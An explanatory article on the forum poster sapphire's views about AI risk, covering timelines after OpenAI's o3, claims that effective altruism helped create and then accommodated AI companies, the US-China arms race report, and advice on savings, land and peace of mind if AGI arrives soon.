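# sapphire (deluks917) on AI risk: posts and arguments on LessWrong and the EA Forum

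## Who is sapphire, and what is there to read?

Sapphire is a pseudonymous poster on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion websites whose users have argued for many years about whether advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm. The account used to be called deluks917, and that name is still in the address of its EA Forum profile. Sapphire writes about AI as a long-time member of both communities, mostly in short comments on other people's posts.

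LessWrong is the main site of the rationalist community, which gathered around it out of an interest in clear reasoning, probability and the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote its core essays, known as the Sequences. The site still points newcomers to a selection of them, for instance in its *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its best-known causes are global poverty, animal welfare and the risks of AI. Many people use both sites.

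The two forums work in much the same way. A post is an article with its own page, where other users can comment. A quick take is a shorter remark on a page that belongs to one user, and only that user can start new threads there. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. An author's profile shows their total karma. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so karma is a rough sign of whether readers found something worth having on the site, but a poor guide to whether it is true.

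### The written record

On 9 December 2025, sapphire's EA Forum profile showed 1,492 karma and 138 comments. Only a small part of sapphire's writing concerns AI. About ten of the roughly forty comments in *All of sapphire's Comments + Replies* on the EA Forum touch on it, some in passing. On the LessWrong page of the same title, as of September 2025, about five of nearly fifty comments concern AI risk. The rest of the writing on both sites covers investing, elections and election betting markets, charitable giving, and the affairs of the two communities.

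The poster's longer arguments have usually been about money. In March 2021 sapphire published two LessWrong posts against the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known, so nobody can expect to beat the market without taking on more risk. The site's *Efficient Market Hypothesis* page lists *The EMH is False* with 61 points and 83 comments, and *Violating the EMH: Prediction Markets* with 40 points and 9 comments. The poster recommended particular trades in both. One was a bet on the site Polymarket that Joe Biden would still be president on 30 April, which paid about 3 per cent in a month.

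The investing posts are somewhat relevant to reading the AI comments because they contain claims that events could test. Some readers objected that the trades relied on cryptocurrency exchanges, which might fail while holding customers' money. In the comments under *People Will Listen*, a follow-up post, one critic complained that the earlier posts gave too little information to judge "the likelihood that you are a genius versus a crank". The poster replied that the trades were public and that a bad result would damage the poster's reputation. In the same reply, the poster estimated expected losses at between 1.6 and 2.75 per cent a year in decentralised finance, where software takes the place of a company, and probably a tenth of that on an ordinary exchange. The poster also invited the critic to bet on whether one such exchange, FTX, would lose a substantial amount of its users' funds within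 a year.

FTX survived that year but went bankrupt in November 2022 with a shortfall of at least $8 billion, and several crypto lenders failed around the same time. The poster would have won the bet, but the confidence behind it was misplaced because it relied on the exchanges' good record over the preceding years, which could not reveal a fraud in progress.

Other calls went much better. The poster reports recommending the cryptocurrency Solana in late 2020, at under $2, before it peaked at $260 in 2021. The poster also reports selling near the top and getting out of FTX in time, though many who had followed the advice held on too long. *Semi conductor AI stocks discussion*, an EA Forum post from about November 2022, opens with this account. It is the only item on AI that clearly predates 2023.

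The post is about AI as an investment. The poster argued that anyone who expects AI to be transformative should consider that when investing, and discussed six companies, beginning with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and including Google, Samsung and Nvidia. The post doesn't discuss AI's dangers. A quick take in *sapphire's Shortform* gives a similar list with weights: 20 per cent in TSMC, 15 per cent each in Nvidia, Samsung, Google and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, and 10 per cent each in Microsoft and Intel.

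Neither handle has any known statement about the dangers of AI that certainly predates 2023. One undated quick take in *sapphire's Shorts* on LessWrong, about the place of AI risk in effective altruism, could be from before then. In a later comment, sapphire mentioned having spent years trying to avoid contributing to the problem, so the lack of earlier statements should not be read as indifference. Nothing on AI that is clearly from 2026 has been found either. Judging by the events they discuss, most of the EA Forum comments were written between early 2023, when news broke that Google had put $300 million into the AI company Anthropic, and 2025, when the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI.

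These comments are awkward source material because most are only a few sentences long and reply to someone else, whose text contains half the argument. The one about Google's investment consists of a question about why Google made it and the observation that Google is a for-profit company. Someone replied that Anthropic is one too, and wondered whether the poster had meant to ask how Anthropic planned to become profitable.

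Probabilities are also rare. On whether our universe is a simulation, sapphire offered 25 to 30 per cent, but warned that "It is really hard to justify probabilities or even settle on them". The comments on AI risk give no such figures, and nobody can check them against events as they could the estimate about exchanges. The comments are fairly good evidence of sapphire's opinions, which are blunt and recur from year to year. They are much weaker as arguments, and a reader who wants to test the reasoning will often have to supply missing steps.

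### The terms and the dispute

Three terms come up constantly in these discussions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend. The fear is that a system more capable than its makers, with goals even somewhat different from theirs, would be very hard to stop or correct. Timelines are estimates of how long until AGI arrives, and "short" timelines are a few years. They matter because research, legislation and new institutions all take time.

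AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign and research group outside both communities, does not accept this framing in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus, arguing that highly capable models already need urgent governance. It also considers effective altruism weak on the social and political effects of AI.

Most people in the two communities take the prospect of AGI for granted, and one of their longest-running disputes is over how to deal with the companies trying to build it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the ties between these companies and those who fear their products to the early 2010s. People who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit then joined organisations such as DeepMind, now part of Google, which gave them more resources and dedicated research time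 than universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated there even as the commercial side of the organisation grew. Companies now develop most of the important components of leading models, and researchers who want to study the newest systems from the inside have few other places to work.

People on both forums call one response to this the "inside game", which means trying to make AI safer by working in the companies, funding them or staying on good terms with them. Its defenders assume that somebody will build AGI anyway, and would rather have careful people at the company, with access to the best models and some influence over how the company uses them. Similar reasoning helps explain why a company that employs safety researchers does not simply stop developing AI. When a newcomer asked about this in *All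 AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, an EA Forum thread, one person answered that company leaders fear losing the race to competitors who care less about safety. The same person added that the leaders underrate the danger, and that a public and verifiable slowdown by the front-runners might slow the whole field.

Opponents think that the inside game contributes to the race, because safety staff make a company more attractive to recruits and more respectable to governments, and some of their work improves its products. Remmelt takes this position in the post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Remmelt also objected to 80,000 Hours listing jobs at these companies, since readers could click straight through to an application without learning the case against working there. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that such a job can be the best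 career step for some people.

Defenders also reply that if safety research inside the companies did net harm, it would seem to follow that the companies should spend less on safety, which sounds absurd. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an opponent can accept that a given company is safer with its safety team than without it, and still hold that the company would have grown more slowly, or met more resistance, if people who feared AGI had refused to join. The two camps differ mostly in their guesses about what would have happened in that case, which no experiment can settle. The same companies might have been slower, or might have moved just as fast with less care.

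The quarrel also involves funders and campaign groups. The largest funder in effective altruism is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has paid for much AI safety research, so its attitude to AI companies matters to many people whose salaries depend on it. PauseAI, a campaign group that calls for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, is well outside that funding arrangement. Its members have protested outside OpenAI's offices.

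AI systems have changed a great deal since most of sapphire's comments appeared. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these models remain imperfect.

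## How dangerous does sapphire think advanced AI is, and how soon?

Sapphire thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and by December 2024 had come to expect AGI soon enough to rule out ordinary long-term plans. This view is spread across about half a dozen short remarks, most of them written in distress.

### The statements in order

The earliest is an answer in *How do you feel no discourse allowed*, an EA Forum thread for sharing feelings, without debate, after several tense days on the forum. Sapphire wrote "Im mostly just depressed about AI progress being so rapid", complained about the bad state of the "safety gameboard" (roughly, the overall position of the people trying to make AI safe), and was angry at those who had contributed to it. Sapphire's comment list shows no dates, but the answer appears beside remarks on news from February 2023, so it probably dates from that month or the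 next, about three months after ChatGPT's release.

Sapphire's clearest statement about danger probably came later in 2023, in a reply to the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake: "if AI is hard to align we all die (or worse!)". This treats catastrophe as almost certain if alignment is hard, but sapphire never gave a probability that alignment is hard.

In late 2024 sapphire was also worried about governments. The trigger seems to have been a November report to the US Congress by its advisory commission on China, which recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In response, sapphire described crying all day over it, called an arms race about the least safe approach there is, and feared that it made literal war more likely. This second route to disaster doesn't depend on alignment being hard, because a war over AGI could kill a great many people even if the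 systems did exactly what their makers wanted.

The remark about timing came a month later, in response to OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, and Stein-Perlman (2024) summarised the results for both forums in *o3*. The model solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, far above the previous record. It also set records in programming and on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, sapphire wrote, "I was still hoping for a sort of normal life." Until then sapphire had hoped for at least another decade of it. That no longer seemed possible, and sapphire called it a rough night.

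Many commenters on the same post were less impressed. They pointed out that o3 did best on well-posed problems whose answers a computer can check, and that its top score on the puzzles had cost thousands of dollars per task. One commenter had written ten private problems about two years earlier to measure progress towards AGI. Models had solved one, with no further progress in a year, and the commenter doubted that o3 would do better. Sapphire didn't address any of these points. The best argument for the poster's reaction is that o3 came only three months after o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and that the cost was likely to fall.

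Soon afterwards, in a comment offering advice on money and politics, sapphire repeated that "timelines are so short" that people should change their plans.

Sapphire's tone was quite different in 2025, in a LessWrong discussion about how people would spend their days after the singularity, the point at which AI far more capable than humans transforms the world. Sapphire was not sure that a life of leisure would ever get old, and added that "post singularity I probably wont need to worry about practical goals". Here sapphire takes for granted being alive and comfortable after the singularity.

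There is little evidence that sapphire's view of the danger changed, and it may not have changed at all. The conditional claim from 2023 left room for a good outcome if alignment proved manageable. Even the bleak advice of December 2024 included owning land and Nvidia options, which are only useful to someone who survives. And a thread about life after the singularity is an occasion to imagine that things went well. Sapphire did clearly come to expect advanced AI sooner between 2023 and the end of 2024, and the mood went from anger to grief to something more relaxed.

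### The exchange with Tamsin Leake

The reply to Leake also contains an argument, the nearest thing to a strategy in the early comments. Sapphire disclaimed any interest in "dignity points" and wanted only to have a positive impact. By this stage the poster thought it better to hope that alignment isn't that hard and to steer events in a good direction. The futures in which it is hard were "lost cause timelines". ("Timelines" here means possible futures, not estimates of when AGI will arrive.)

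Leake replied that dignity points already mean having a positive impact. Leake also argued that alignment is still very likely to be hard, in which case people will need Leake's plan, and that the difficulty of alignment is a "logical fact", so there is no separate set of easy timelines to save.

Leake is right on the first point. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested in 2022 that people who expect humanity to lose should still try to improve its odds, and should count each improvement as a gain in dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which rises with the probability of survival, so the project that most improves humanity's overall chances also gains the most dignity. The goal sapphire rejected was therefore, taken literally, the same as the poster's own.

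The third answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. One is about location, as when a passenger wakes up on a train and doesn't know which of two towns is outside the window, though both exist. The other is about what follows from fixed facts, such as whether some enormous number is prime, where the answer is the same everywhere. Leake puts alignment in the second group, because whether it is hard depends on how minds and learning algorithms work. If it is hard, it is hard in every future, so giving up on the hard case means giving up on all of them.

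This is a fair objection to sapphire's wording, but it weakens the advice much less. People can reasonably assign probabilities to logical facts they haven't worked out, and bet on them. A mathematician who thinks a number is 60 per cent likely to be prime should bet that it isn't if the odds are good enough.

For example, suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that alignment is hard, and can spend a year on one of two projects. The first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but only if alignment is hard. The second would cut it by 10 points, but only if alignment is fairly easy.

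| Project | Gain if alignment is hard (60%) | Gain if it is easy (40%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the hard case | 1 point | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points |
| Work on the easy case | 0 | 10 points | 0.4 × 10 = 4 points |

The easy-case project is nearly seven times better, even though this person thinks the hard case is more likely. One person's year of work would achieve only a tiny fraction of these amounts, but the comparison depends only on their ratio. At 60 per cent confidence that alignment is hard, the easy-case project is better as long as its gain is more than 1.5 times the other's (0.6 divided by 0.4). With the table's ten-to-one ratio, the hard-case project is better only when that confidence exceeds about 91 per cent.

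So sapphire's conclusion can survive Leake's objection, though on different grounds from the ones sapphire gave. It requires only that effort help much less in the hard case than in the easy one, not that the hard case be hopeless. Leake's "very likely" might mean 70 per cent or 95 per cent, and if effort helps ten times as much in the easy case, those figures lead to opposite advice.

The two would have to argue about the ratio, and there are several reasons to think that ten to one is too favorable to sapphire's argument. If most people follow this advice, hardly anyone will be working on the hard case, and the first few who do may find easy things to try. In the example, hard-case work becomes the better choice once a year of it is worth more than about 6.7 points.

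Steering can also backfire. Someone who hopes that alignment is easy might take a job that speeds up AI because they think careful people should be in the lead, which would do harm if alignment is hard. If the easy-case project added 2 points of risk in the hard case, its expected gain would fall from 4 points to 2.8. Sapphire could answer that no one can add risk to a lost cause, but that seems to conflict with the words "or worse". If some failures are worse than death, a future in which alignment fails could still be made worse.

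Slowing AI down also complicates the choice, because it would help in both cases and probably most in the hard one, where researchers need the extra time. In December 2024, sapphire advised, among other things, pushing for governments to take over the AI companies, partly in the hope of slowing progress. On this point sapphire had moved towards Leake's view, or at least had stopped treating the hard case as hopeless.

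The split into hard and easy is also crude. The LessWrong post *How hard a problem is alignment my opinionated answer* argues that making AI safe looks harder than making steam engines safe but probably less hard than the Apollo programme, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. It argues that some older worries don't apply to today's language models, but still doesn't expect the field to finish in time at its present rate. If that is roughly correct, the most likely case is that humanity could solve the problem with enough people and years but may not get them. Extra work would matter most in that case, which neither "lost cause" nor "not that hard" describes well.

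### Later evidence on timing

Sapphire named no year for AGI, so nobody can score the December 2024 comments as a forecast. The hoped-for normal decade would have lasted until about the end of 2034. But readers can still compare the general claim that very little time was left with the forecasts of people who gave dates.

The most useful comparison is with Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), the post under which sapphire wrote that timelines were so short. Published two days after the o3 announcement, it gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Jurkovic defined AGI as a system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. The o3 results had not changed this forecast much, because Jurkovic already expected AGI soon.

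In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median two years later, to the end of 2029. The predictions for 2025 had held up pretty well overall but were a bit too optimistic about AI's abilities, and progress had less effect on the real world than expected. On 17 November 2026 Jurkovic returned to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on research and development at Anthropic. METR is a research group that measures what AI models can do. The newest figure assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The February edit did not include that condition, so part of the move may come from a change in the question.

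The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its update for the first quarter of 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative was to keep all its human software engineers. Jurkovic's forecast moved later in the same quarter. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for irreversible decisions, but none of these medians goes beyond 2029, so all of them fall before the end of the decade that sapphire was hoping for.

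METR's own measurements support the same conclusion. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR found that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Jurkovic had predicted in 2024 that AI agents would be doing coding tasks of several days by the end of 2026. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, although a model that fails half the time is hardly competent in the everyday sense.

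The doubters who commented on the o3 post still have a partial case. METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, the kind of problem they said o3 was good at, though METR also found that models were improving on work that is hard to score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 forecast, distinguishes sharply between the two kinds of work. Its author expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take humans years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need little new thinking. The same author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent.

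## Why does sapphire blame effective altruism for the state of AI?

According to sapphire, one reason AGI is so near is that people who feared it helped to start, fund and staff the companies now racing to build it. Effective altruism's leaders then stood by these companies, sapphire argues, because they liked being close to money and power. The argument is spread over about ten comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

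### Where the companies came from

The claim about causes appeared in early 2023, in an EA Forum discussion of Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020). Effective altruists often argue that the best charities do vastly more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea think the same reasoning implies a long tail of harm, with well-meant projects that are vastly worse than useless ones. If so, a class of projects can do net harm even when nearly every project in it does good.

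Sapphire's "less theoretical example" was that "the top 2-3 current AI labs are all downstream of AI safety!" Sapphire was "not sold on 'more than anyone'", probably a reference to a February 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

The history mostly supports sapphire. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, was already worried that advanced AI might destroy humanity. The founders approached their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start. Altman and Elon Musk both warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence before they and others launched OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Its early investors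 included Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, who all also gave money to AI safety.

But AI safety and effective altruism are different things. DeepMind is older than the name "effective altruism", which dates from 2011, and the movement's organisations didn't found OpenAI either, though they did help it grow. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. The grant was large for OpenAI, which spent roughly $32 million in 2017. One defender of the grant, who had gone over the history with Karnofsky, thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, and that it would probably have raised funds and created its for-profit arm sooner. The accusation fits Anthropic best,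 since much of its early money came from the movement's funders.

One reader replied to sapphire that without these companies the same people might all have worked at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. The reader accepted sapphire's history and disputed only whether the result was bad. The point is reasonable about Anthropic but odd about DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014. The reader also didn't consider how fast AI would have developed. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google was slow to offer the public a chatbot until OpenAI released ChatGPT. With the same people inside a few big companies, the work might have been less careful but also slower. Anyone who thinks safety researchers are short of time could reasonably prefer that, though nobody knows how long the delay would have lasted.

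### Money and family ties

At about the same time, sapphire wrote that "Effective altruism's meta-strategy is about friendliness to (tech) power". Sapphire argued that technology billionaires fund the movement, that it recruits at elite colleges, and that it values good relations with AI companies too highly to oppose them. One person replied that this didn't seem a bad strategy, since the movement would otherwise be ignored. Another gave the example of Russian medical charities, which had to support the government and may have helped persuade people that public health care was working.

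In the second half of 2024 sapphire named Karnofsky and Moskovitz, and said that Karnofsky, who had done much to shape the movement's AI policy, was married to the sister of Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic. The claim is correct but understates the tie. Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei is also a founder of Anthropic and its president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, later left Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

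Moskovitz also had a financial interest in Anthropic. He reportedly moved much of his stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. That would stop him from profiting personally, but his charitable budget would still depend partly on how well the company does.

Sapphire goes too far in saying that Moskovitz and his wife have "control over almost all EA institutions", because a funder who can close an organisation by withdrawing its money still doesn't run it day to day. Sapphire also called Open Philanthropy capricious, but seems not to have answered a reader who asked in what way. Outsiders do find the funder opaque, which is a less serious fault. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen was surprised to learn that Open Philanthropy's team for comparing catastrophic risks no longer existed, and asked for more public clarity about the funder's relationship with effective altruism.

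Sapphire thought that these conflicts explained much of the movement's "strange approach" to AI policy. The dates only partly fit that explanation. When Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI in 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit without shareholders and Anthropic didn't exist, so nobody chose to work with AI labs in order to protect a stake in Anthropic. The friendships and the engagement did exist, and may have made it easier to trust the people at OpenAI, but a sincere belief that somebody would build AGI anyway would have led to the same grant. The conflicts are a good reason for outsiders to check the leaders' judgement, but they don't show that it was corrupt.

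By 2025 sapphire was accusing ordinary members as well. Sapphire wrote that most effective altruists want to be rich and close to power, and that "getting in early on a rising power (AI companies) is not altruistic", especially when rising valuations bring early staff millions. In an older comment, sapphire had claimed that people in the movement don't donate 10 per cent of their income until they earn around $1 million a year. Another reader posted a chart of survey data, and Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor, noted that the line for people who had pledged to give 10 per cent reached that level just below $300,000. Kaufman suspected that the line's fit was misleading anyway.

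Sapphire's better point in the same exchange was that it takes very little altruism to care whether you and everyone you know will die, so working on AI risk is weak evidence of generosity. But a large salary is also weak evidence that the work does harm, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Sapphire had also been recommending shares in Google and several chipmakers since about 2022, though buying shares in a big listed company helps it far less than working there.

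A related complaint was that the movement had not been candid about its focus on AI. When 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI, sapphire called this less a pivot than "a codification of what has been long true". The poster said that many editions of the movement's handbook used their introductions to other causes to argue for working on AI, and that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, heavily favoured AI work. Sarah Cheng of CEA disagreed. In her experience of teaching the introductory course with the previous edition, AI basically didn't come up until the week on the long-term future. She also thought animal welfare was more common than AI safety in recent data on where CEA staff donate, though only some of the staff had taken part. Her answer addresses the handbook better than it does sapphire's broader claim that the most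 influential people had always cared most about AI, which data on staff donations can't settle.

### The inside game

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production. A year earlier OpenAI had argued that developing AGI sooner might be safer, partly because there would be fewer spare chips on which a new system could suddenly grow more powerful. Making many more chips would undercut this argument. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, sapphire called the two communities' inside game "genuinely embarrassing to me as a longtime community member", and added "Quokkas gonna quokka". A running joke compares rationalists to quokkas, small Australian marsupials with little fear of people, because rationalists supposedly can't imagine that anyone would lie to them. At least one reader found the comment incomprehensible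 and downvoted it.

Someone who had advocated the strategy early on gave a more useful reply, arguing that people inside the companies probably learn how things work and what will matter in ways that outsiders can't. They also doubted that the inside game was the whole community's strategy, and pointed to PauseAI's protests outside OpenAI.

Both points have some force. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the article on harmful charity, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and has since used what he learned there to forecast and warn. But his departure also exposed a weakness in the argument. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, but if others signed, what they had learned was much less useful to the public, at least until OpenAI dropped the agreements under pressure in May 2024.

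The board seat tested the inside game more directly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose members included Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, he was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The inside game had helped produce a board with the formal power to remove the chief executive, but that power turned out to have little force against the employees and the main investor. Defenders of the 2017 grant reply that prediction markets gave Altman a real chance of staying out, so the failure wasn't obvious even that week. That weakens the charge of stupidity, but the seat still gave much less control than it had seemed to.

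### The arms race

On the day sapphire spent crying over a congressional report, sapphire also confessed that "we contributed to this". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published the annual report on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), Tong reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy. In a post the same day, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare.

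Larks (2024) shared the Reuters story on the EA Forum, and sapphire's confession appeared in the comments. Sapphire cited as evidence *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at FTX's charitable fund and then at OpenAI. The essays predicted AGI by about 2027 and argued that America must get there before China. Sapphire wrote that many important people had read them and that Aschenbrenner had promoted them hard, but that "the background work predates Leopold's involvement." Another commenter thought Ivanka Trump's retweet of the essays might have been significant.

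The user akash agreed that the essays had probably been influential, but asked whether "we" had made Aschenbrenner write the chapter on China the way he did. Akash also asked which earlier work from the movement argued for an arms race, since the consensus seemed to be against a war between great powers. Sapphire doesn't seem to have named any. Michael Dickens, another forum member, was saddened by the report and thought its recommendations were very bad, but didn't feel he had contributed. He said he could perhaps have done more to prevent it, though it wasn't obvious what.

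Akash is right that opposing a race is different from starting one, and sapphire's comment conflates the two. But the movement could still have contributed to a race without anyone in it wanting one. To convince officials that AGI could kill everyone, campaigners first have to convince them that it would be enormously powerful, and some officials will conclude that their own country should get it first. This probably explains only a small part of the report, however. The commission has existed since 2000 to study the risks of competition with China, and by late 2024 anyone could see what ChatGPT could do. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which interviewed two of its members the following February, also found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. Sapphire was horrified at a government race, but was recommending nationalisation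 within about a month.

### Who should go, and what should replace them

In May 2024, sapphire replied to a LessWrong quick take about the OpenAI grant. Its author had argued that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any further say in AI safety. Sapphire went further, and wanted everyone who had pushed working with AI companies to retire "or be forced to retire". Sapphire saw "no need to blame anyone for mistakes", because the decision makers had had their reasons, but wrote that they "chose wrong and should not continue to be leaders".

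One reader asked whether everyone whose decision turns out badly should have to retire, and whether that would discourage bets that are likely to fail but have positive expected value, meaning they are worth making on average. Sapphire apparently replied, but the reader couldn't see how the reply was relevant and explained that the bets in question were good by the community's shared values, not for personal gain. The reader later accepted that sapphire had probably meant only this strategy, not every failed decision.

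Suppose, for illustration, that half of all leaders have sound judgement and their ambitious bets fail 60 per cent of the time, while the other half's bets fail 90 per cent of the time. If 100 leaders each make one bet, 30 sound leaders and 45 unsound ones will fail. A leader who has failed is then 40 per cent likely to be sound, down from 50 per cent. The failure justifies some loss of trust, but a rule that retires everyone who fails would remove 30 good leaders along with the 45 bad ones.

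Others in the thread suggested better evidence than the outcome. One would look at whether leaders had listened to critics or used their influence to silence them. Another pointed out that if the strategy was obviously bad, somebody should have said so at the time. At least one participant reported having argued against it publicly since 2018. If leaders heard such warnings and dismissed them, sapphire's case becomes much stronger. Routinely removing leaders who fail would also favour those who do very little, because people notice failed projects far more readily than projects nobody attempted.

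Some months later sapphire suggested founding new charities instead, arguing that changing the existing movement is difficult but anyone can start an organisation with a better culture. Such a charity could take money from individual effective altruists, but not from any source connected to Open Philanthropy, CEA or Moskovitz. A reader named huw replied that AIM, which trains people to found charities, was already doing this well in global health and animal welfare, though without the openness of effective altruism as a community. The advice is harder to follow in AI safety, because Open Philanthropy has been by far the largest funder in the field.

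### Did others come to agree?

Some people agreed with sapphire, and a few went further. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, announced in 2025 that she was leaving the EA Forum. She wrote that she had been telling people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from within, while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She now regarded the movement as part of the enemy and would no longer be friends with anyone working at an AI company. Sapphire had complained the year before that effective altruists were far too trusting of their leaders and far too critical of "people like Holly".

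Several readers thought Elmore was unfair. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts. Another cited a survey of forum users in which 13 per cent wanted AGI never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed AI up. A third reader replied that Elmore was really criticising people who expect AGI to be catastrophic but stay friendly with the companies. The survey doesn't address that charge, but it counts against sapphire's harsher remarks about ordinary members, since most of them seem to want something the companies don't.

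The division also became more visible outside effective altruism. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025) sorts AI safety people into two camps, one of which tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies over binding law. Its author invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement on superintelligence. None did, though Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky has been preparing his own critique, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* he asked readers to check one of its central claims before he published the rest.

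Others want the movement to be more involved with AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) argues that the movement should take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected problems such as the concentration of power. Meanwhile, Anthropic's employees are becoming a major source of donations. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* expresses unease about this but says the money will probably do good, and finds nothing like the corruption of the FTX years.

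In 2026 another forum member proposed tests of whether such money would compromise the groups that are supposed to watch Anthropic. If it does, within five years more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety non-profits should come from Anthropic's wealth, and groups that call for binding limits on the most advanced AI should grow more slowly than the rest.

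## What does sapphire say people should do if little time is left?

Sapphire's advice on what to do if little time is left is in one comment of a few hundred words, written in late December 2024 under Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. The comment has two lists. Sapphire says people without special connections should look after their money and state of mind, while people with connections and skill should try to get the government to take over the AI companies.

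Jurkovic wrote mainly for people who could get a job with some influence, and advised them to join the few places that would have leverage over what happens. Jurkovic left the AI safety community off the list of important players because outsiders without much capital of any kind would have little effect. Sapphire began with advice for those outsiders. Neither of sapphire's lists includes working at an AI company, which fits sapphire's contempt for the inside game.

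### Savings, land and peace of mind

Sapphire told people without connections to avoid tying up capital in plans they couldn't easily get out of. Sapphire also told them to make whatever spiritual preparations suited them, such as meditating, going to church or talking to loved ones, and perhaps to look after their physical health. Most of this is good advice even if AGI is 20 years away, and it requires very little sacrifice.

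Jurkovic thanked sapphire for the comment and responded by adding a section on adaptability and resilience to the post. There, Jurkovic recommended thinking through possible futures so that events come as less of a shock, and warned against sacrificing health to work longer hours. Jurkovic wanted people to stay calm because they would have decisions to make. Sapphire's advice to prepare the spirit "for what may come" sounds closer to preparing for death.

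Sapphire made an exception for housing, because "land on Holy Terra" (Earth, in the science-fiction game *Warhammer 40,000*) might stay valuable in many scenarios. One reader had just bought land and planned to build a small house that would need few outside supplies. Another, Jeremiah England, replied that automation could make houses much cheaper to build, and that residential land gets nearly all its value from infrastructure and nearby jobs. If many people moved away, a particular plot might lose most of its value even while land in general became more expensive.

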